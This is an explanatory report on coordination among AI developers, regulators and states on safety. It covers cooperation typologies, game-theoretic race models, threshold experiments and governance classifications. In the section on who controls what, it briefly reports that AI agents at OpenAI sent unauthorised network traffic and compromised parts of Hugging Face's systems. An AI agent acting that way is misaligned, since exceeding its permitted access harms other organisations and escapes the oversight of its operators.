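# How AI developers, regulators and states coordinate on safety: the main classifications and where current arrangements fit

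## What counts as coordination on AI safety, and what are its basic patterns?

Coordination on AI safety is the process by which AI developers, regulators and competing states adjust how they handle AI's dangers in response to one another. It mainly concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the systems built on them. A small number of companies train these models, people in nearly every country use them, and a fault or misuse in one place can do damage in another. In 2023, 28 countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration, which described many AI risks as "inherently international in nature". Since then, companies have made pledges to one another and to governments, the EU has begun to apply a statute, and states have opened talks and set up institutes to test models. These arrangements differ widely in who writes the rules and whether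 anyone can enforce them, although words such as "commitment", "framework" and "accord" are used across all of them.

### Who controls what

Developers, the companies that train frontier models, decide what to build, how to test it and when to release it, and they know the most about their models. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), whose contributors include people from Alibaba Cloud, Tencent and the University of Cambridge, notes that outsiders cannot easily tell from a company's statements alone whether its safeguards are fully in place. But a developer cannot control what its rivals do. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) argues that if one company pauses while the rest carry on, it could lose years of work without making the world any safer. Developers can also misjudge what their own systems are doing, even with full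 access to them. In May 2026 engineers at OpenAI noticed unauthorised network traffic from AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision), but they understood its wider significance only after an audit in July. By then the agents had compromised parts of the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

Regulators are public bodies with legal power over companies. They can demand information and impose penalties, but only within their own jurisdiction, and they usually know less than the companies do. OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019) gave two reasons to doubt conventional regulation of AI: the pace of the technology and the large gap in information between developers and regulators. The information gap has not closed. The World Internet Conference assessed 24 countries on public evidence up to the end of August 2026 and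 found that 16 had relatively stable arrangements for setting and updating standards, but only six had such arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. The sample was selective and can't be used to rank countries, but it suggests that many authorities have standards in place and receive little information about failures.

Governments can influence AI safety in more ways than anyone else, since they legislate, fund research, buy AI systems and negotiate with other governments. But they depend on the companies they regulate for their own operations and sometimes for investment and tax revenue, and no government can legislate for another.

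Some governments have set up institutes, such as the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, to test models. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) lists ten countries and the EU's AI Office as members of an international network of such bodies. The network has since dropped "safety" from its name and is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The institutes give governments technical knowledge that ministries lack. For example, the UK institute published a report in December 2025 that drew on evaluations of more than 30 frontier systems. A minister, a regulator or the developer still has to decide whether to act on the test results.

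Third-party evaluators are outside bodies that test a developer's models or check its safety practices. They see only what the developer agrees to show them. They can ask, warn or publish, but at most companies they cannot stop anything. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that the central defect of the present system is that different parties hold the ability to build, the ability to check and the authority to stop, and no structure connects them. Three of the four authors work on tools for reviewing decisions, so their remedies call for some caution, but their description of the problem does not depend on those remedies. The World Internet Conference takes a similar view, that no single country or actor can easily cover the whole chain from spotting a risk to responding to an incident.

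### Coordination, collaboration and cooperation

Researchers do not agree on what to call the ways AI developers, regulators and states interact. In *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) use "coordination" narrowly, to mean that several parties acknowledge a shared view or agree on a common goal, then pursue it independently and in parallel. They use "collaboration" for pursuing a shared goal jointly, and "cooperation" for both. They count the Seoul Ministerial Statement of 2024 as coordination because ministers from 27 countries and the EU reaffirmed a shared intent to guide AI towards good uses, without any joint effort to act on it. The American and British AI safety institutes' joint test of OpenAI's o1 model was collaboration by their definitions.

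Rivals who work side by side expose more to each other than rivals who work in parallel. The paper rates the risk of giving away sensitive information as minimal for writing shared protocols and moderate for joint evaluations. Joint evaluations carry more risk because a serious test of what a model knows about weapons draws on specialist knowledge that a state may not want to share.

They also concede, in a footnote, that scholars have reached little consensus on the terms. Castañer and Oliveira, in *Collaboration, coordination, and cooperation among organizations*, reviewed the management literature because of the same confusion, and thought recent attempts to redefine the words were premature. The dividing line is different in international relations. Keohane, in *After Hegemony*, separates cooperation from both discord and harmony, where each actor's self-interested policy happens to further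 the others' goals. Two developers that both run a security test because their customers want one are in harmony, and neither has adjusted to the other. They cooperate when their policies would otherwise clash and they negotiate a change.

None of these usages covers everything that happens in AI safety. A law that compels a developer to test its models is hardly the parallel pursuit of a shared goal, and a developer that drops a test because a rival has dropped it is not cooperating with anybody. Yet in both cases an actor has changed its conduct on safety because of someone else. From here on, "coordination" has a broader sense and means any way in which separate actors adjust their conduct on safety to one another, whether by agreement, command or rivalry. Coordination in this sense is not always good, since two companies that cut corners in step are also coordinating. The definition excludes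 harmony and any decision that a company makes without regard to anyone else.

### Agreement, command and rivalry

In a cooperative arrangement, the parties set the rules by agreement and none can command the others. A developer changes its conduct because other developers have agreed to change theirs. The parties may still compete for customers. OpenAI describes developers as cooperating when they take appropriate precautions, which they are more willing to do if they are confident that their competitors will too. The weakness of these arrangements is that parties can leave. A contract binds only those who sign it, and Rosenbacke and colleagues expect it to be least binding when it is most needed, because a company that faces a halt to years of valuable work can withdraw, restructure or move the work abroad.

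In a hierarchical arrangement, an actor with authority sets rules for the others and can punish a breach, so a company does not have to rely on its rivals' promises. OpenAI cites the EU directive that required electronics manufacturers to switch to lead-free solder to sell in the European market. A manufacturer that complied had little to fear from one that kept using lead. The drawback is that the rules apply only within the authority's jurisdiction, and governments generally have no higher authority to set rules for them.

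In a competitive arrangement the actors share no rule, and each sets its own level of safety in response to its rivals. A company may shorten its testing if it fears a rival will launch first, or lengthen it if customers ask who checked the system. Rosenbacke and colleagues hope competition will lengthen testing, arguing that a hospital or a bank can adopt an AI system only as fast as it can defend the resulting decisions. They admit that this depends on buyers, insurers and investors asking how systems were checked. If nobody asks, the first company to spend money on governance gets nothing for it.

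Real arrangements mix these patterns. Scholars of world politics used to draw a sharp contrast between competitive anarchy among states and authority within them. *Theories of international regimes*, by Haggard and Simmons, traces the interest in international agreements partly to a sense that this contrast was overdrawn, because advanced industrial states did cooperate. Similarly, two AI developers may compete to release first, share information about a security threat and obey the same European law. Governments sometimes steer companies without commanding them, by convening and supporting them (orchestration) or by letting them see that legislation will follow if they do nothing (the shadow of hierarchy).

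### Self-regulation and co-regulation

Self-regulation means that an industry writes rules and applies them to itself, work that a state might otherwise do. After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, American nuclear operators created and funded a private body, INPO, that evaluates plants and shares the results within the industry. Researchers working on recombinant DNA also regulated themselves. They declared a voluntary moratorium, then met at the Asilomar conference in 1975 to assess the risks and draw up tiered containment rules. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) credits those rules with decades of research free of any documented public health incident. Self-regulation cannot take all the credit, because in 1976 the US National Institutes of Health made containment rules a condition of its funding. An AI developer's own safety policy is a looser case of self-regulation,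 since no rival has agreed to it.

In co-regulation, the law sets the duty or the goal, and companies or private bodies fill in the detail or check compliance. The UN's scientific panel on AI lists one version, called regulatory markets, in which companies buy oversight from private supervisors that governments license and supervise. Co-regulation brings in expertise that the state lacks, but the companies or private bodies involved may have a stake in the outcome, and a legal duty does little if compliance is poorly checked. The American aviation regulator let Boeing check its own 737 MAX, which contributed, along with other failures, to two crashes that killed 346 people.

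### Five questions to ask of any arrangement

Five questions help describe how a particular arrangement works: who makes the rule, what makes it binding, who checks compliance, what happens after a breach, and who is inside or outside the arrangement. The labels above give little of this information.

Most of these questions have precedents in Elinor Ostrom's research on shared resources. She studied fisheries, irrigation districts and forests that communities had managed for generations without private owners or state control, and found that the arrangements that lasted tended to share certain features. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) lists eight, including clear boundaries, a say in changing the rules for those affected by them, monitoring, and sanctions that increase with the seriousness of the offence. These four correspond closely to the questions about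 insiders, rule-makers, checkers and breaches. AI also requires asking what makes a rule binding, because a pledge and a statute can have identical wording.

Bank supervision is a useful test of the questions because it has followed more than one pattern. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that the New York clearing house supervised its member banks before the United States had a central bank, and that supervision later became statutory. National authorities now supervise banks by law, while the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a body of central banks and supervisors, develops common standards for them.

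| | New York clearing house | National bank supervisor | Basel Committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who makes the rule? | The member banks | The legislature, and the supervisor under powers from the legislature | Central banks and supervisors from 28 jurisdictions |
| What makes it binding? | The terms of membership | Statute | No law of its own; members write the standards into national rules |
| Who checks? | The clearing house, when rumours spread about a member | Supervisors with access to the bank | Mainly each national supervisor at home |
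| What follows a breach? | Publication of the findings, then suspension or expulsion | A ladder from a letter, through orders, to loss of the licence | Pressure from other members |
| Who is inside? | Member banks only | Banks that the country licenses | The 28 jurisdictions; others may copy the standards |

These answers make the clearing house a cooperative arrangement, even though its members had given it the power to expel one of them. The national supervisor is hierarchical, while the Basel Committee is a cooperative arrangement between public authorities. Banking regulation therefore includes both types, so calling for AI regulation "like banking" doesn't specify which one is meant.

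The formal answers can also mislead. The Swiss supervisor, FINMA, had broad powers over Credit Suisse, used many of them and voiced concerns about the bank for years. But it never used its strongest power, and in 2023 the bank collapsed over a weekend. The answer about breaches should therefore cover both the penalty available and any penalty actually applied. The answer about checking can mislead if it leaves out who pays the checker. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen signed off the books of Enron, an energy company that paid it millions, and neither firm survived. For software on which astronauts' lives depend, NASA uses a separate team of checkers with its own managers and budget.

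### What a typology is for

Sorting arrangements this way makes it possible to compare cases that share no vocabulary, such as a nineteenth-century bankers' club and a committee of central banks. It also helps identify what an arrangement lacks. In September 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, promised outside evaluators permanent access on the same terms as an employee. This improves checking but does not change the response to breaches, because the evaluators still cannot halt anything. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose to fill this gap by writing a stop power into the access contract, limited to a published list of actions such as a training run above a stated size. They would pay the supervisors from a common fund so that no developer pays its own supervisor. It is unclear whether developers would sign such a contract.

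Garrido-Merchán sets three tests for a useful typology: its dimensions should rest on a clear concept, its classes should overlap little enough that a case can be placed, and together the classes should cover the field. The last two are hard to satisfy together, because broad classes cover most cases but group unlike ones, while narrow classes multiply until each case has its own. To deal with this, Garrido-Merchán profiles each institution on a forty-cell grid that sets five resources AI depends on, such as data and computing power, against Ostrom's eight features. The grid captures combinations that a single label would hide, but it is hard to keep in mind.

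Using three patterns and five questions is a compromise between the label and the grid. The patterns are few enough to remember, and they cover almost all coordination, broadly defined. Many cases will fit two patterns, and the questions are needed to describe those cases. Under a regulatory market, for instance, the duty is hierarchical because a government imposes it, but a private firm checks compliance. That firm competes for the business of the companies it inspects, and this competition may lower inspection standards while the written law stays the same.

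## What problems must coordination solve?

Whether an arrangement works depends partly on the problem it has to solve. A published promise may be enough for two developers who each want to be careful as long as the other is, but it does little if each would gain by breaking it. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, distinguishes such cases by their players, the choices open to them and the payoff each player gets from every combination of choices. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), which tests language models on strategic scenarios, matches capability races with the prisoner's dilemma, the adoption of safe practices with the stag hunt, and standard-setting with coordination games.

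In this example, two developers are each about to release a model. Each can choose Careful, which means finishing the safety tests first, or Fast, which means releasing without them. The payoffs below are illustrative and cover everything a developer cares about, including profit, reputation and its own losses in a disaster.

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
|---|---|---|
| Both Careful | 3 each | 4 each |
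| One Fast, one Careful | 4 for Fast, 1 for Careful | 3 for Fast, 1 for Careful |
| Both Fast | 2 each | 2 each |

### The prisoner's dilemma

With the payoffs in the first column, a developer always gets 1 more by choosing Fast: 4 instead of 3 against a Careful rival, and 2 instead of 1 against a Fast one. Both developers therefore choose Fast and get 2 each, although they would get 3 each if both chose Careful. This is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player can do better by changing only its own choice. Promises don't help, because each developer would gain by breaking its promise even if it fully trusted the other.

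A penalty for going Fast helps if the developer's expected loss, which is the fine multiplied by the chance of detection, is more than 1. The chance of detection must therefore exceed one in four with a fine of 4, and one in two with a fine of 2. Larger fines can make up for weaker inspection, but only up to the amount the company can pay.

Repetition can also help. Suppose each developer stays Careful until the other goes Fast, and then goes Fast for good. A developer that cheats gains 1 in the current round and loses 1 in every later round, so it gains nothing overall if each round has at least an even chance of leading to another. In *The Tragedy of Productivity*, Dasdan (2025), an independent consultant, doubts that this can work for AI, because such results require patient players, endless repetition and actions that everyone can observe. Developers do much of their work in private,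 and a sudden breakthrough could end the repetition.

### The assurance game

The assurance game is also called the trust dilemma or the stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. In the second column of the table, Careful is the better reply to Careful, perhaps because a developer that rushed a release would lose its customers. Fast is still the better reply to Fast. The game therefore has two equilibria, and both developers prefer the one in which both are careful.

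A developer's best choice depends on *p*, its estimate of the chance that its rival will choose Careful. Careful has an expected value of 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) and Fast has an expected value of 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so Careful is better when *p* exceeds 50%. Credible information about the rival can therefore be enough to make a developer choose Careful, even without a fine. For example, each developer might be willing to wait for an outside evaluation before launch if it could see that the other was waiting too. But two developers that would both prefer mutual caution will still race if each puts the other's chance of being careful at 40%.

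### Choosing a common standard

Sometimes the players mainly need to make the same choice. If two developers grade safety incidents on different scales, their reports are hard to compare. Each may want its own scale to become the standard but still prefer the other's scale to having two. Game theorists call this the battle of the sexes. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, gives an example from the nuclear field, where the International Atomic Energy Agency supplies a standard vocabulary for incidents so that organisations don't have to negotiate meanings during a crisis. Agreeing on the standard is the hard part. Once everyone uses it, nobody gains by leaving, so the body that maintains it often doesn't need the power to punish.

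In the game of chicken, by contrast, each player wants to choose the opposite of what the other chooses. Suppose we change the prisoner's dilemma above so that each developer gets 0 if both go Fast, because disaster is then almost certain. A developer that expects its rival to be Careful will go Fast, and one that expects its rival to go Fast will be Careful. Reassurance backfires here, since a developer that trusts its rival to be Careful has more reason to go Fast.

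### Five factors that favour cooperation

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, then at OpenAI, derived general advice from a payoff table of this kind in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). In their table, a developer receives *a* if both developers cooperate, *b* if only it cooperates, *c* if only it defects and *d* if both defect. If *p* is the probability that the other developer cooperates, cooperating is rational when *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* is greater than *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*. Each of the five factors changes one term in this comparison.

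| Factor | Change | Example |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | *p* rises | A developer lets outsiders see its release decisions |
| Shared upside | *a* rises | Customers pay more for safer systems |
| Low exposure | *b* rises | A developer that waits loses few customers |
| Low advantage | *c* falls | A regulator fines a developer that skips tests |
| Shared downside | *d* falls | Courts hold developers liable for harm |

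A change that is enough to produce cooperation in one game may have no effect in another. If *b* rises from 1 to 1.5 in the assurance game, the trust a developer needs falls from 50% to about 33%. The same rise changes nothing in the prisoner's dilemma, because Fast remains the better choice at every level of trust. Askell and colleagues argue more generally that any adjustment that solves a prisoner's dilemma would also solve a stag hunt, but one that solves a stag hunt may not solve a prisoner's dilemma.

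They also ask why drug companies, which also gain from speed, do not race to the bottom on safety. Their most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and market pressure make companies in older industries bear more of the cost of failure. They argue that these forces are weaker in AI because customers can't easily judge a model's safety and much of the harm may fall on people who never bought it.

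The analysis assumes that companies care only about profit, which is meant as a worst case and not as a description of real companies. It also sets aside some complications it acknowledges: real cooperation comes in degrees, a company may defect without meaning to, and others may be unable to tell whether it has kept an agreement. Uncertainty about compliance makes building trust particularly difficult, since a developer that can't tell an honest mistake from cheating may retaliate against the mistake.

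### A model of the race to be first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models safety as a matter of degree, whereas a payoff table treats it as a choice between two options. Each of *n* teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety finishes first, so every precaution slows a team down. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

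A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − *e* if another team succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, a team does not mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*. The cut also adds *ε* to the risk of disaster in the 1/*n* of cases in which the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when *se*/*μ* = 1/*n*, which gives

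*s* = *μ*/(*en*), and a probability of disaster of 1 − *μ*/(*en*),

as long as *μ* is below *en*. Above that point every team chooses complete safety. The paper derives similar formulas for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With *μ* set at 1, the three formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| What teams know | Two teams, *e* = 1 | Five teams, *e* = 1 | Two teams, *e* = 0.5 |
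|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% |
| Their own capability | 67% | 83% | 56% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 83% | 42% |

Danger rises with enmity between teams, and usually with the number of teams. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a lot. Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. Surprisingly, danger is lowest in every column when teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own. When everyone's capability is public, the leading team takes only as much care as its lead allows, and its safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by *e*.

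The 2013 model has a finish line, and each team chooses its safety level only once. Askell and colleagues think AI may instead be a perpetual race to stay ahead. In that case, developers can watch one another and respond, which the model does not allow.

### When rivals can watch and respond

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model a race with no finish line. Two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. When the more capable firm's capability exceeds safety knowledge, both firms face a risk of disaster that rises with the gap. A disaster would permanently end both firms' profits. Until then, each firm's profit grows with its own capability at rate *α* and shrinks with its rival's at the lower rate *β*.

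The result depends on the effective hazard, a single number for how dangerous it is for both firms to race when they start with capability and safety level. If it is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), the firms race. If it is above (1 − *g*)*α*, always racing is no longer an equilibrium, but keeping pace with safety is. Between the two cutoffs, both outcomes are possible. For example, with *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.

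The middle range resembles the assurance game, because both firms prefer pacing but neither can bring it about alone. In one of the paper's examples, a leader gets 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit if it slows down for a rival that never does, and 0.3448 if it races at once. Racing is therefore the better choice, though only by about 1.5%.

Below the lower cutoff, each firm earns more when both race than when both pace, so the firms face what game theorists call deadlock rather than a dilemma. The public may still be in danger, since the model includes only the firms' lost profits and no one else's losses. Neither firm wants an agreement to pace, so someone outside would have to impose a rule or make the firms bear more of the losses.

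Fudenberg and Koh find that faster safety progress favours pacing and impatience favours racing. In their model, firms may also hide new capabilities until they deploy them. In the middle range, if the maximum risk is low enough, pacing then survives only when the delay is short, because a long delay lets a firm that cheats build a large lead before its rival can react. Armstrong and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion, that information about capability adds to the danger, but the teams in their model choose only once and can't use what they learn to respond to a breach. Transparency is therefore more likely to help where developers can slow down or speed up in response to what they see.

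People in a laboratory race respond to their rivals. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 online participants played in pairs, each as a company choosing between Safe and Unsafe development. A Safe choice moved a player forward 1 step, and an Unsafe choice 1.5. In each round, players earned 1 each if both chose Safe and 2 each if both chose Unsafe. If only one chose Unsafe, that player earned 2.4 and the other 0.6. The player further ahead at the end won a prize of 100, but could lose everything with a probability that rose with their share of Unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

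The researchers had registered two main predictions in advance, and both failed. Players chose Unsafe about as often under a 60% maximum as under a 90% maximum, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. In later analysis, the rival's last move was the best predictor. When the race was level and a player had just chosen Safe, the player's odds of choosing Unsafe next were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks.

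These findings need confirmation because the researchers reached them after the planned tests had failed. The paper recommends policies that reduce competitive pressure, but the experiment did not test that remedy, since every pair faced the same competitive structure. It also did not test shared catastrophe, since each player risked only their own earnings. A follow-up, *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), gave the same game to frontier language models and extended it to more than two companies. The models followed more extreme strategies than people did, which makes them doubtful substitutes for human players.

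### AI safety as a public good

When many developers benefit from the same safety work, each may free ride by leaving it to the others. A company pays for its own safety measures but gets only part of their benefit. This is a prisoner's dilemma with many players, in which each does better by not contributing but all do worse if nobody contributes. The same problem affects public goods, which people can use without leaving less for anyone else and from which nobody can be excluded. In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues give a stable climate and the eradication of disease as examples, and ask whether the safe development of advanced AI is another.

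Safety work is not always a public good. A company that keeps a method for detecting dangerous behaviour secret can exclude others from using it, so the method is a public good only if it is published. Blomquist and colleagues also note that some safety research advances capabilities, so sharing it can spread abilities that governments would rather contain.

Even when others free ride, a state or company with enough at stake may provide a good alone. The economist Mancur Olson called a group with such a member "privileged". A leading AI power might, for instance, set and enforce safety standards for its own reasons and benefit everyone else. Blomquist and colleagues warn that acting alone could still provoke further racing.

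Mengesha argues that developers underinvest in preparing for accidents because the benefits are spread across society, while the costs fall on those who slow development or keep staff and equipment in reserve.

### Experiments with uncertain thresholds

Some public goods require a minimum total effort, and people behave differently when they know what that minimum is. Suppose ten developers can pay into a common safety fund, and a disaster costing each of them 30 will follow unless the fund reaches 100. If the other nine have paid 90 in total, the last developer can avoid losing 30 by paying 10, so it has a strong reason to pay without being forced. Barrett, who worked out the theory for climate treaties, wrote that "nature herself enforces an agreement" in such a case.

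Now suppose the required total is equally likely to be anything from 50 to 150. Each extra unit a developer contributes within that range lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point. That unit costs the developer 1 and saves it only 0.3 on average, so it keeps its money. Yet each unit would save the ten developers 3 between them, so uncertainty about the threshold has turned a coordination game into a prisoner's dilemma.

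Economists have tested this with real money. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* describes a typical experiment, in which players can invest their own funds in imaginary emission cuts and all suffer heavy losses if the group crosses a dangerous threshold. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) used such an experiment to question the usual description of climate negotiations as a prisoner's dilemma. Groups that knew the threshold could cooperate even if they did not know how bad the damage would be, but cooperation collapsed when they did not know where the threshold was.

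Whether paying is worthwhile also depends on the amount of uncertainty. In the example above, it is worthwhile if the range of possible thresholds is narrower than 30 units, and not if it is wider. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) predicted such a dividing line in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* and found that behaviour changed sharply around it.

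Another experiment, *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game*, found that every group that knew the exact threshold succeeded. Groups did particularly badly when they did not even know the probabilities of the possible thresholds, although early signals of willingness to contribute helped. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* reviews these experiments and reports that an uncertain threshold still produced more cooperation than no threshold.

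Mengesha applies these results to frontier AI and argues that cooperation is fragile as long as developers disagree about where unacceptable risk begins. He also says that uncertainty about the consequences makes cooperation collapse, but Barrett and Dannenberg found that it did not. The result about location does apply to AI, and it exposes a weakness in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where both firms can see exactly how far safety has advanced. Nobody can measure that for real AI systems. Developers probably don't know the odds either, so they most resemble the groups that did worst.

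Other parts of the comparison are weaker. In the climate experiments, everyone's contributions add up, so one player can give more to make up for another who gives less. With AI, one careless developer may be enough to cause a disaster, however careful the rest are. Developers can also profit from approaching the danger, and they differ far more in size and knowledge than players who start with the same money. The experiments give good reason to expect trouble when developers cannot agree on a danger line, but they can't show how much agreement would be enough for AI.

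### Dilemma, assurance game or neither?

Researchers disagree about which game describes AI rivalry. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues formally that rival powers face a prisoner's dilemma. It defines a country's security as its own AI capability minus *ψ* times its opponent's, where *ψ* measures how intense the rivalry is. A country that pauses while its opponent continues becomes less secure, so both cut safety to a minimum.

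However, the formula has no term for a disaster that harms both sides, and the conclusion depends heavily on that omission. Even without such a term, the formula does not always give a dilemma. If both countries gain one unit of capability, each one's security changes by 1 − *ψ*. When *ψ* is below 1, both countries are better off if both race than if neither does, which is called deadlock.

Dasdan also argues that AI development is a prisoner's dilemma, because it has many independent actors, choices that harm others, a reward for defecting, a loss for everyone if all defect, and no easy way to enforce cooperation. His paper is a preliminary draft written with AI assistance. The reward for defecting is the point in dispute, since the other four conditions could also hold in an assurance game.

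*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, is an assurance game. Because such a race could end in disaster for both sides, each state would prefer joint restraint to racing ahead alone. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) extends this view with a model in which two states either race or pause. The state in front may be able to pause from a position of strength, while the one behind is tempted to cut corners to catch up. But if leaders think disaster is unlikely, or expect the winner to escape it, the race becomes a prisoner's dilemma again.

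A third view is that the situation may not be a two-sided race. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that so far only Washington appears to promote the idea of a race to superintelligence, and warns that this could provoke Beijing into racing. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race between two equal sides but acknowledges that private companies and smaller states may also be involved. Developers also have less reason to race if being first brings little advantage, which Askell and colleagues consider possible.

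Two developers going Fast look the same whether they are in a dilemma, an assurance game or deadlock. Telling these apart requires knowing how a developer would act in situations that may not have arisen yet.

| Test | Dilemma | Assurance game | Deadlock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would it accept an enforceable limit on both sides? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Would it stay Careful without a penalty if it were sure that its rival would? | No | Yes | No |
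| What would change its conduct? | A penalty, or lasting retaliation | Credible information about its rival | An outside rule, or a higher estimate of its own risk |

Public statements are weak evidence of which problem developers face. Fudenberg and Koh record that in September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower development of AI capabilities, and that the leaders of several other American AI firms soon voiced support. A developer in a dilemma would say the same, since it too gains if everyone slows down. A developer in deadlock might say it to help its reputation. A developer's behavior after outside inspectors confirm that its rival has slowed would be better evidence, especially if the developer could speed up unnoticed. Internal estimates of the risk of disaster and of the value of a few months' lead would also help, because the payoffs depend on them.

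Developers may be playing different games. If developer A has the assurance payoffs from the first table and developer B has the dilemma payoffs, B goes Fast whatever A does, and A also goes Fast because it does not want to be Careful alone. An expected penalty above 1 on B for going Fast would be enough to make both Careful, provided A knew about it.

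## How do political scientists classify rule-making shared between states and firms?

A penalty that makes developers careful could come from a legislature, a trade association, or customers who take their business elsewhere. Political scientists have classified such arrangements for decades, mostly by studying other fields, such as forestry, chemicals and clothing. Their classifications mostly measure different things, so they conflict less than they may seem to, and each helps with one or two of the five questions.

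### Hierarchy, market and network

Economists used to contrast markets, in which a company buys what it needs, with hierarchies, in which it does the work itself under its own managers. Powell (1990), in *Neither Market nor Hierarchy*, added the network as a third way of organising production, in which independent parties deal with one another repeatedly and rely on reciprocity. He found examples in craft and high-technology industries. A building contractor may go back to the same electricians for years without employing them or inviting rival bids for each job.

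Networks are hard to distinguish precisely from other forms of organisation. Powell wrote that a network's members agree not to pursue their own interests at the others' expense, but a commentary in P2P Foundation's *Forms of Economic Organization* points out that this happens in other organisations too. *Beyond Hierarchies and Networks* describes a test based on structure, in which members of a network deal with outsiders directly, while those in a hierarchy go through the highest rank.

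Scharpf's *Institutions in Comparative Policy Research* (2000) lists four modes of interaction in public policy: mutual adjustment, negotiated agreement, voting and hierarchical direction. A country's institutions determine which are available. Under Margaret Thatcher, the British government could settle almost any major question by hierarchical direction. A German government had to negotiate with coalition partners, a second chamber and regional governments, and could not command the central bank or the constitutional court. Scharpf thinks neither system is always better. He argues that Germany's many vetoes favoured successful economic policy from the 1950s to the end of the 1980s, but observers blamed the same vetoes for policy failures in the 1990s, when the country needed major changes.

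Mutual adjustment corresponds to what earlier sections called a competitive arrangement. In *Notes Toward a Theory of Multilevel Governing in Europe*, Scharpf (2001) describes, for example, how even progressive American states in the early twentieth century could not restrict child labour, for fear of losing market share to states that allowed it. Negotiated agreement corresponds to a cooperative arrangement. When every government has a veto, negotiators can adopt only what all of them prefer to the status quo, although side payments and package deals sometimes make more solutions acceptable. Voting is harder to place, because the members agree to the procedure but a majority can then bind the rest.

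Scharpf also warns against treating all competition as a market. Competition among firms presumably benefits consumers, but governments competing for investment tend to benefit mobile companies and investors at the expense of people who cannot easily move. "Market" is therefore a misleading name for rivalry over safety, where the people at risk may not be anyone's customers.

### The governance triangle

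Abbott and Snidal (2010), in *Strengthening International Regulation Through Transnational New Governance*, classify schemes by who governs them. They study voluntary rules on labour, the environment and human rights that apply directly to international business. Each corner of their triangle stands for one group: states, firms or non-governmental organisations (NGOs). The larger a group's share in running a scheme, the closer the scheme sits to that group's corner. "NGO" is a broad category here and includes trade unions, student groups and socially responsible investors. The triangle has seven zones:

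| Who governs the scheme | Example | Year |
|---|---|---|
| States | Germany's Blue Angel label for greener products | 1978 |
| Firms | Responsible Care, the chemical industry's response to the Bhopal disaster | 1987 |
| NGOs | Rugmark, a label against child labour in carpet-making | 1994 |
| States and firms | Equator Principles, environmental and social standards for banks | 2003 |
| States and NGOs | Principles for Responsible Investment | 2006 |
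| Firms and NGOs | Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies sustainable forestry | 1993 |
| All three | Kimberley Process on conflict diamonds | 2003 |

Before 1985, nearly all the rules in these fields came from states and international organisations. NGO schemes and company codes multiplied from the mid-1980s, and by the late 1990s large multinationals were expected to have a code. Joint schemes came later. The zones for states alone and firms alone contain many schemes, while the zone for states and NGOs contains almost none.

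These schemes are voluntary in that no law requires them, but many companies join because customers, campaigners or a trade association insist. This outside pressure matters for the problems Abbott and Snidal study, which resemble the prisoner's dilemma, such as costly limits on pollution. Their study leaves out the choice of technical standards.

A scheme's position on the triangle is only approximate, as Abbott and Snidal acknowledge. A group may dominate the drafting of a rule but have no part in checking compliance, and its role can change over time. The triangle also leaves out treaties, which reach companies only through national law. It is most useful for identifying who makes a rule, and is of little help in judging whether anyone follows it.

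### Orchestration and delegation

Abbott and Snidal use "orchestration" broadly. One of their examples is the National Environmental Performance Track, which the US Environmental Protection Agency launched in 2000. Companies received public recognition, fewer inspections and faster permit decisions if they promised to do more than the law required and let outsiders audit their environmental management.

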